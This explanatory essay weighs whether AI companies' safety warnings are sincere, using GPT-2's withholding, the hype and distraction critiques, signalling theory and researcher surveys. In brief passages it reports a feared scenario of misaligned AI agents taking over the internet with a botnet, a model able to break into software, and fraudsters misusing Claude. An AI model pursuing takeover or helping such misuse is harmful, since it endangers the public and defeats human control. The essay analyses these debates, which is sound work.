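# Are AI companies' safety warnings sincere? Motives, conduct and the forecasting record of lab leaders

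## What AI companies say about safety, and what "sincere" can mean

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also warn the public about them. These companies, known in the field as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). The heads of most of them have said in public that AI could threaten human survival. They cite the same danger when they hold a model back, postpone work or ask governments for new laws, but they keep building AI. Within a fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to list on the stock market (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

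AI labs talk a great deal about the harm their products could do, mostly in the future, which is unusual for an industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the American cigarette makers, who spread doubt about the harm from smoking. Cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

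Critics see AI companies' safety warnings as marketing or as a bid for favourable laws. Defenders think the people giving the warnings mean what they say. A third group agrees that they mean it but thinks commercial pressure decides what the companies do. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), who sides with the defenders, lists the motives that critics usually allege: hyping the product, distracting people from harms AI already does, and regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry serve its established firms.

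Outsiders have trouble judging whether the warnings are sincere because the labs work with models that nobody else has seen yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in September that the labs are often warning about progress the public can't see, yet "almost every version of the pitch sounds suspicious". The labs invite suspicion by racing to build future AI that they say will be dangerous.

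The main events run as follows.

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and kept the full version back for fear of misuse, as it explained in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).
- **Spring 2022:** Anthropic trained its first Claude model and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).
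- **November 2022:** OpenAI (2022) launched the chatbot ChatGPT as a free "research preview".
- **May 2023:** The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to break into widely used software, to some 40 organisations, as an earlier edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.
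- **12 September 2026:** Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours, by the account of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic listed on the stock market, in what the Associated Press reported as the largest initial public offering on record.

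### Four kinds of statement, five audiences

A safety rationale is a public statement that a company did something, or wants something done, because of AI's dangers. A warning on its own also counts, because whoever gives it wants people to heed it.

Warnings vary widely in how much they commit the speaker to. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", a claim nobody could ever prove wrong. By September he was more specific and gave a time frame. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

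Companies also cite safety to explain why they are withholding or delaying something. They did so with GPT-2 and Mythos, and Altman did so in September when he announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

AI companies also make promises about safety. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. Labs now put such commitments into safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost as much access to a lab's systems and staff as an employee has. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

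Finally, Amodei asked governments to require every frontier lab by law to accept such evaluators. His follow-up essay in November went further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses its principles for legislation, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

The sorting is useful because different evidence bears on each kind. We can check a warning against later events and estimate how much money a delay cost. A promise has a wording and a date, so anyone can look up whether the company kept it. For a request for law, it helps to ask who would gain if it passed. In practice the kinds appear together. The opening pages of Amodei's September essay, for example, contain a warning, a promise and a request.

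A single statement can also address several audiences. In its GPT-2 post, OpenAI explained to researchers why they could not have the model, urged governments to monitor the effects of AI, and told anyone excited by the work that "we're hiring". A sentence that pleases one of these groups may alarm another. The table lists plausible gains and losses for each pairing but does not estimate their size.

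| Audience | Warning | Withholding or delay | Promise | Request for law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Danger may look like power, or scare buyers off | Raises interest in the product, but sends buyers to rivals meanwhile | Reassures careful buyers until the company breaks it | Clear rules may reassure them, or slow down the products they want |
| Investors | Hints at a technical lead, and also at lawsuits and bans | Hints at a lead, but postpones revenue | Lowers the risk of scandal, but ties managers' hands | May keep small rivals out, or cap growth |
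| Recruits | Draws people who want to work on the danger, and repels those who think nobody should build it | Shows that safety staff have a say, but frustrates people who want to ship | Draws the cautious, who will be the first to notice a breach | Pleases those who want regulation and annoys those who don't |
| Lawmakers | Gets the company a hearing, and perhaps a harsher law than it wanted | Suggests that companies can restrain themselves, or that the product needs a regulator | May stand in for a law, or give lawmakers a text to make binding | Gives the company a part in the drafting, and invites the charge of regulatory capture |
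| The public | May earn credit for candour, or cause fear and anger | Looks careful, or looks like a stunt | Builds trust that a breach destroys | Looks responsible, or self-serving |

There is evidence for some of these. The warnings do not seem to have driven customers away. By Axios's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April 2026, while its chief executive was warning of catastrophe about as often as anyone in business. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings advertise the technology's power. The revenue figures are consistent with that, but they fit equally well with a good product selling despite the warnings.

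Safety warnings could either deter investors or attract them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？*, reported a discussion among editors of the technology outlet TechCrunch. Sean O'Kane joked that Anthropic's lawyers must be working out how to tell investors that the product might destroy humanity, and that this would have a material adverse effect on the business. Kirsten Korosec answered that investors might not react badly to such a disclosure, because they may see danger as a sign of a technical lead. She also thought that many of the researchers and executives were truly worried.

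The losses are easiest to see in politicians' reactions. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X. Within about a day Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and even Ted Cruz, usually one of the strongest advocates of outrunning China, said that AI needed guardrails. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". A lab that warns of danger can therefore expect some politicians to call for a ban and others to scorn the warning, which makes warnings an odd way to seek publicity.

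Still, safety warnings can help the companies in Washington. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited experts and former government evaluators who thought the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years.

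### Four questions that get run together

Suppose a lab leader says that AI might kill everyone. A listener could ask at least four things:

- Does the speaker believe it?
- Is it true?
- Does the company act on it?
- Does saying it help the company sell?

Sincerity is a matter of belief alone: a sincere speaker believes what they say, and may be mistaken, or may do nothing about it.

A warning can be sincere even if it is wrong, the speaker does little about the danger, and the warning brings in business. Suppose Marta runs a firm that makes an industrial solvent, and she tells a trade magazine that the fumes may cause lasting nerve damage. She believes it and won't let her own children into the workshop, but ten years of studies show that she is wrong. Throughout those years her factory has poor ventilation, because a proper system would cost a year's profit. Orders rise after the interview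 because readers assume that such a harmful solvent must strip paint well. Now suppose her brother runs a rival firm and makes up the same claim about his own solvent to get into the magazine. If studies later find that his solvent does cause nerve damage, his warning was true even though he was lying when he gave it.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and author Newport argues that if the companies truly believe their products might do the harm they warn about, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are cynics who profit from other people's anxiety. This leaves out people who think AI is dangerous but also think that stopping alone would make things worse, as Amodei says he does. He argues that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits, including cures for most major diseases,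 or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. This reasoning may be bad, and it is certainly convenient for someone who runs an AI company, but people can sincerely hold convenient views. Newport's moral objection would still stand if Amodei meant every word.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, treats sincerity and conduct as separate questions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for argument's sake that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself. In his newsletter on the same subject, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was very concerned and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", a complaint about conduct that does not depend on whether Amodei is honest.

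It also matters whose belief is in question, because people within a company disagree. According to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had come to doubt by November 2026 that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, so the worry is not confined to press releases. The report is much weaker evidence of what the chief executives think.

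People's beliefs can also shift towards what benefits them without anyone lying. Anthropic partly acknowledged this in 2023, when it explained why it expected rapid progress and added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". Someone whose salary, shares and friendships all depend on AI being momentous may well come to believe that it is. That person is sincere by the definition above, which is one reason why proving sincerity would settle less than either side tends to hope.

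### Cheap talk, costly signals and likelihood ratios

Nobody can observe Amodei's or Altman's motives directly, so the evidence has to come from what they say and do. Game theorists, who study how people act when the outcome depends on what others do, draw a distinction that helps in judging this evidence.

Cheap talk is a statement that has no downside for the speaker, so an insincere speaker could make it as easily as a sincere one. It can be honest, but it doesn't help listeners tell honest speakers from dishonest ones. The 2023 extinction statement comes close to cheap talk because it was only 22 words long and committed its signatories to nothing. It also left out the call for a pause made in an earlier open letter that Altman had criticised (Fortune, 2023). A chief executive who privately thought the risk was nonsense could easily have signed it. Not every company's leaders did, though,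 and the Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's had not.

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of motive because an insincere actor would lose too much by copying it. A ten-year guarantee on a washing machine works this way, because a firm that makes bad machines would go broke honouring it. The act has to be a worse deal for an insincere actor than for a sincere one, so a large sacrifice is not enough by itself.

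Coxon's resignation is a fair example, since, as one of the TechCrunch editors pointed out, he gave up a job over what he said. But it is evidence of his own sincerity, not that of the labs he was accusing. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) says that Musk gave up nothing by his three-word endorsement, while Amodei's essay was "costing" him "everything". The claim about Musk seems right, but the one about Amodei is too strong. The President's hostility was a real setback, but Anthropic held its record share sale two months later. Altman's delayed listing is harder to interpret. Putting off a big share sale looks expensive, but a company might do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and the Associated Press described the stock market that month as jittery.

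The likelihood ratio measures how much an act should change a listener's mind about whether a leader is sincere. It is the probability that a sincere leader would act that way, divided by the probability that an insincere one would. If both would be equally likely to sign a statement, the ratio is one, and the signature shows nothing about sincerity. The further the ratio is from one, the more the act shows.

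On the night of 12 September, Berkowitz reported, David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of the slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else a trick to sway the election. In effect he was asking for a costly signal. But a sincere lab might also refuse, if its leaders feared that less careful rivals or Chinese developers would overtake it. To use invented numbers, suppose 4 in 10 sincere labs would slow down alone, and so would 1 in 10 insincere ones, perhaps for the good press. Slowing down would then be four times as likely from a sincere lab as from an insincere one. Carrying on would be only 1.5 times as likely from an insincere lab as from a sincere one, since 9 in 10 insincere labs would do it and so would 6 in 10 sincere ones. Refusing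 the dare would therefore be some evidence of insincerity, but far too little to justify saying "we'll know".

Readers who disagree with those numbers can substitute their own. Newport in effect assumes that almost no sincere lab would keep building, which makes every further month of building strong evidence of insincerity. Two weeks after the dare, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Whether that counts as accepting the dare depends on how long the pause lasted, what OpenAI gave up by pausing, and whether a lab afraid only of lawsuits would have done the same.

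## The view that warnings of danger sell the product

Critics who say the labs' warnings are marketing make two arguments. The hype argument is that a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one, so warnings attract customers and investors. The distraction argument is that talk of extinction helps the companies by drawing attention away from harm their products already do. Many people hold both views, but either could be right without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

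### The hype argument

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, puts this view bluntly in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He says some entrepreneurs, whom he doesn't name, have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, since anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!" He adds that fear is a cheap way to get people talking about a company, and that it lets the company present itself as a saviour by promising that its own AI, unlike its competitors', will be safe.

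Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, points to the companies' big investments, which now have to pay off. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes his parody of the companies' pitch, "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call doom scenarios an especially clever type of hype. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, summarises their argument that a story about machines that might kill everyone implies the machines have extraordinary powers and casts their makers as heroes whom the rest of us have to trust. Horgan himself compares AI moguls to mobsters setting up a protection racket.

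Outsiders can spread this kind of hype too. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and presents them as dangers.

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. If a company says its AI could cause a catastrophe, people who believe the warning will also believe that the AI is very capable.
2. Customers pay for capable AI, and investors pay for a share in it.
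3. So the warnings bring in money.
4. The company's leaders know this, and it is why they give the warnings.

Step 1 would fail for most products, because being dangerous doesn't usually mean that a product works well. A leaking gas boiler can kill a family, but it doesn't heat the house any better than a safe one. AI is different because the disasters people fear from it would mostly come from its being very capable. A system that could take over the internet could presumably also process a company's invoices.

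Step 4 is the weak one because it doesn't follow from the other three. A sincere warning can also bring in business, as Marta's did in the solvent example. Ng more or less concedes this. After listing the incentives, he says that any one person's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about policies. He also describes how people can drift into alarmism. Someone makes a mild remark about danger, gets attention and praise, says something stronger the next time, and then feels bound to stay consistent.

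### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

People who argue that the warnings are hype often cite GPT-2, a model that OpenAI held back in February 2019, as an early case. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word. The company published only a version about 8% of that size, without the training data. OpenAI's list of possible abuses included misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing, but not an AI escaping human control.

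The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to give the field more time to discuss what to publish. But *Wired* ran the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told readers in a headline to brace for the robot apocalypse.

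Many researchers harshly criticized the decision. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a fearmongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also led machine-learning research at Nvidia, called it "Malicious BS". She also argued, according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), that such models cost so much to build that academics fall behind when rich labs keep their results private.

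Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, wrote on his blog that GPT-2 was good but ordinary science that any of dozens of labs might have produced within a month or two. He therefore couldn't see what withholding the model would achieve. He also noticed that the big news stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's post, and thought OpenAI had probably arranged the coverage. Even so, he found it plausible that the people at OpenAI were sincerely worried after seeing the fake articles their model could write.

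*OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019) set out the case for a publicity motive in more detail. OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, so it evidently wanted coverage, and coverage probably brings in donations, which mattered because OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time. On how outsiders could know that money and influence weren't the main motive, Lowe wrote, "The short answer is: we don't." He believed OpenAI all the same because he had been an intern there and knew many of the people, which is a reasonable ground for him but not much help to anyone who hasn't met them.

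One could also oppose the decision without doubting anyone's honesty. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. He argued that governments have to restrict access to uranium, but that the best protection against faked photographs is that everybody knows about Photoshop. On that view, OpenAI should have released the model widely so that people learned to distrust text. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more heavily on social media for the truth.

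OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a larger version in May, one about half the full size in August, and the full model in November. By August, more than five groups had told the company they had reproduced GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. By then, researchers at Cornell had also tested GPT-2's articles on readers. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples.

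OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which accompanied the full model, reported mixed findings. Readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, by doing so themselves for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company knew of nobody who had done it.

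That result does not show that the full model was harmless, because OpenAI had been withholding it. The result is still informative, because smaller versions had been public for months, and Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had recreated GPT-2 and published his version by August. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying, since such models were the best tools for detecting the fakes they produced.

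Others thought the exercise was useful as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. The start-up Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI followed with staged releases of their own, though the institute's head, Oren Etzioni, doubted that the fanfare had been warranted. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, said he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private. At least one hostile outsider with no stake in OpenAI's publicity therefore found the reasoning persuasive.

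Critics see the episode as a case of crying wolf that bears directly on Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in 2026, because three of the seven people who wrote the 2019 post (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark) went on to co-found Anthropic. Defenders can answer that OpenAI never claimed to be sure, that it released the model once the evidence looked reassuring, and that some of the abuses it listed did arrive with better models. For example, Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Anthropic caught North Korean fraudsters using its model Claude to get IT jobs at American companies.

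GPT-2's release is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. The company spent nine months on staged releases and misuse research, which counts slightly in its favour because a publicity stunt would have needed only the February announcement. But OpenAI had nothing on the market in 2019, so it lost no sales by waiting.

### Which dangers, when, and to whom

If warnings are advertisements, we would expect companies to stress dangers that make the product look powerful, such as AI takeover or mass unemployment, and to keep quiet about those that make it look shoddy, such as invented facts and leaked customer records. We would also expect them to warn most when they have something to sell, and to direct the frightening warnings at the people who pay.

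The dangers that labs choose to warn about give critics some support. Amodei's warnings about job losses could almost serve as advertising to employers who want to cut their wage bill. But the labs also publicise embarrassing failures. In 2019 OpenAI mentioned that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Anthropic, working with the testing firm Andon Labs, let Claude run the vending machines at its San Francisco office. Kahn recounts that Claude told staff to pay into an account that didn't exist, stocked up on tungsten cubes, and gave every Anthropic employee a 25% discount, although nearly everyone in the building was an employee. A company trying to sell Claude as a tool for running businesses might have left these failures out, although funny failures can also be good publicity.

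Labs often warn of danger around the launch of a new model, but that is also when a new danger would appear. Honest and dishonest companies would therefore behave much alike, so the timing of warnings is weaker evidence of motive than critics suppose. Better evidence is whether the warnings stop when they become awkward. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law that makes developers of powerful models disclose how they are guarding against catastrophe, while the White House wanted a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. That September Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for the heads of leading technology companies. Anthropic kept issuing warnings, which a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have toned down. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, offered another commercial explanation, that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture.

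The labs also speak differently to different audiences, and they don't win customers such as hospitals by warning that the software may end civilisation. When Kahn asked Anthropic's executives why businesses buy Claude, they talked about reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs the company's Americas operation, said customers ask, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

Anthropic's television advertising is much better evidence for the critics. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes a commercial called "There's hope in hard questions". It opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd under facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Whatever Amodei believes in private, his company paid to put AI's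 dangers in an advertisement, presumably because someone there thought it would help the brand.

### Do the warnings help or hurt sales?

Safety does seem to sell to businesses. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce towards closer ties with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its rivals. By late 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 300,000 business customers. Figures the companies gave investors that summer put Anthropic's revenue from selling API access to its models at $3.1 billion and OpenAI's at $2.9 billion.

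Those figures have other explanations. Claude was long the best model at writing code, which is why the design company Figma chose it for a new product. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, chose Claude for parts of its office software because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and offers Claude through the world's largest cloud service. Kahn himself thinks Claude wins business customers largely because it does their work better.

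The word "safety" is also ambiguous. The customers Johnston described wanted a model that was hard to trick and wouldn't leak their secrets, which a bank can want without having any opinion on human extinction. Their preference is good evidence that caution sells, but hardly any evidence that fear does. Only Ng's saviour pitch uses both, because the company persuades buyers that AI in general is dangerous and then offers them the safe kind. Anthropic's commercial comes close to this.

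The claim that warnings attract investors has a problem with cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the rush of development then made people worry about catastrophe. In that case, warnings and investment would rise together even if no investor had listened to a warning.

Gioino thinks the warnings do harm. Ordinary advertisers carefully avoid linking their products with danger, and airlines learned to do so early. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s carriers had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security in response to a wave of hijackings and bomb threats.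 In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn said the bombing finally convinced the industry to drop the word "safe" for good.

If airlines are a fair guide, talk of danger repels customers, contrary to the hype argument. But a nervous passenger can avoid a plane crash by staying at home, while cancelling a subscription protects nobody from a rogue AI, so fear of catastrophe gives customers no selfish reason to stop buying. Gioino also accepts that the warnings worked on the engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors who take talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence.

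Goodwill among the wider public has fallen. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei denies that he or other chief executives caused the decline with their warnings. He blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

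The polls can't settle that dispute, but a Gallup finding favours Amodei. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years before it fell, although lab leaders were already warning of extinction in 2023. The warnings may still have damaged trust, but they can't fully explain its fall. Distrust also hasn't visibly reduced the companies' sales, since people kept using AI more while telling pollsters that they didn't trust it.

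### The distraction argument

Bender and Hanna are also among the best-known advocates of the distraction argument. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list what AI already does to people. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of wages. They accuse corporate labs of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and urge lawmakers not to fall for it. Their reasoning has four steps:

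1. The public and lawmakers can give only so much attention to AI.
2. Talk of extinction uses up attention that present harms would otherwise get.
3. With less attention on present harms, governments do less about them.
4. This suits the labs, because rules on present harms would cost them money now.

This becomes a charge of insincerity only if critics add that the labs talk about extinction because it sells the product. Some of the best-known complaints were about an open letter from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, that asked labs to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors objected to it in March 2023. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint about "fearmongering and AI hype". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they insisted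 that the harms from AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. But the letter is a poor example of the labs' own marketing, since it came from a nonprofit and asked them to stop work. GPT-2 doesn't fit the argument well either, since the dangers OpenAI named in 2019 were fake news and spam.

Experiments can test step 2. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of harm today or a benefit, and then said what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, people were much more concerned about the immediate risks. So people do not seem to have a fixed amount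 of worry to divide between dangers, at least over the length of a survey.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that parliaments and newspapers might work differently from the experiments, because a committee has limited days for hearings and a research funder has a limited budget. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented. Bender and Hanna offer an example from the summer of 2023, when AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. In their view, the commitments were toothless and hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones.

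That shows what the companies chose to emphasise, but not that anything else lost out. Without those commitments, the White House might have secured firmer ones on discrimination and surveillance, or it might have secured nothing. To show distraction at this level, someone would have to find a bill, hearing or research grant on present harms that lost its place to one on extinction.

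## The view that the warnings are sincere

According to the hype and distraction arguments, the labs talk about catastrophe because it benefits them. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls such stories "clearly false". He says that AI experts outside the companies worry just as much as those inside, that the lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be very stupid. He also lists people who left lucrative jobs to raise the alarm.

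Alexander has loyalties in this debate. In 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, with Daniel Kokotajlo, who is on his list. However, most of his evidence is public, so readers can check it themselves.

### Researchers who don't run AI companies

Alexander's main evidence is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In 2024 they questioned 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. By his figures, over half gave AI at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity or causing a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority.

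That question covers more than extinction. A researcher who expects people to live on comfortably under permanent machine control could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, acknowledges that nobody can tell how respondents divided their probability between these outcomes, and that extinction may account for only a small part of it.

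The answers also depend on wording. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, each person got one of three versions of the question at random. Respondents asked whether AI advances would cause such an outcome gave a median answer of 5%, while those asked whether *human inability to control* AI would cause it gave a median of 10%. These probabilities are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%.

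The *FAQ* also discusses an experiment by other researchers that found a much larger effect. They told people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were almost a million times lower than when people answered in ordinary percentages. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and that somebody who believes the risk is 0.0001% would round it to 0 or 1, not to 5. Her reply seems right, though limited, and the 5% figure still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

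Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. It also pointed to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has come to treat AI as one of the main threats to humanity. A biased set of respondents would be a bigger problem than a leading question, and 85% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 didn't take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a biased set of respondents can matter. The audience at a Harvard event on the risk of AI destroying humanity answered a nearly identical question, and their median answer was around 50%. They had chosen to attend, so they weren't a representative sample.

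AI Impacts tried to avoid this. It described the survey in the invitation as being about "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and it offered participants money for their time whatever their views. The best check is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined to sound an alarm.

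Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, well over a thousand published AI researchers put it at 5% or more. That is enough to support Alexander's argument that if so many people without an AI company to promote believe in the danger, a commercial motive isn't needed to explain why Amodei or Altman would. The researchers didn't simply pick the idea up from the labs' publicity either. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5% in the 2016 survey, when OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic didn't exist.

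Alexander's "just as concerned" claim is harder to establish. The 2023 survey supports him, with a median of at least 5% among both academic and industry researchers. But *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth, although 20 of the 25 named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Amodei's warnings depend heavily on such fast progress, so on this point he has less support outside the labs than the survey's median suggests.

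The survey is also better evidence that researchers are worried than that their worry is justified. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know a lot about machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Grace says the forecasts disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, but she doesn't claim that they are reliable.

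Alexander's other independent witnesses are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance of it destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio also began warning about AI that year. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Hinton only after he resigned, but he gave up the job that might have given him a motive when he began his campaign.

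LeCun is the only one of the three prizewinners who isn't alarmed, and the only one with a company. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. If the warnings were hype, we would expect the opposite pattern, though three people are a very small sample. A financial stake in AI doesn't refute LeCun or Amodei, and if it is a reason to discount warnings, it is also a reason to discount reassurance.

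### What the leaders said before they had companies

In October 2013 Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on the danger of superintelligent machines. MIRI published a 62-page transcript of the conversation. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time, and he founded Anthropic more than seven years later.

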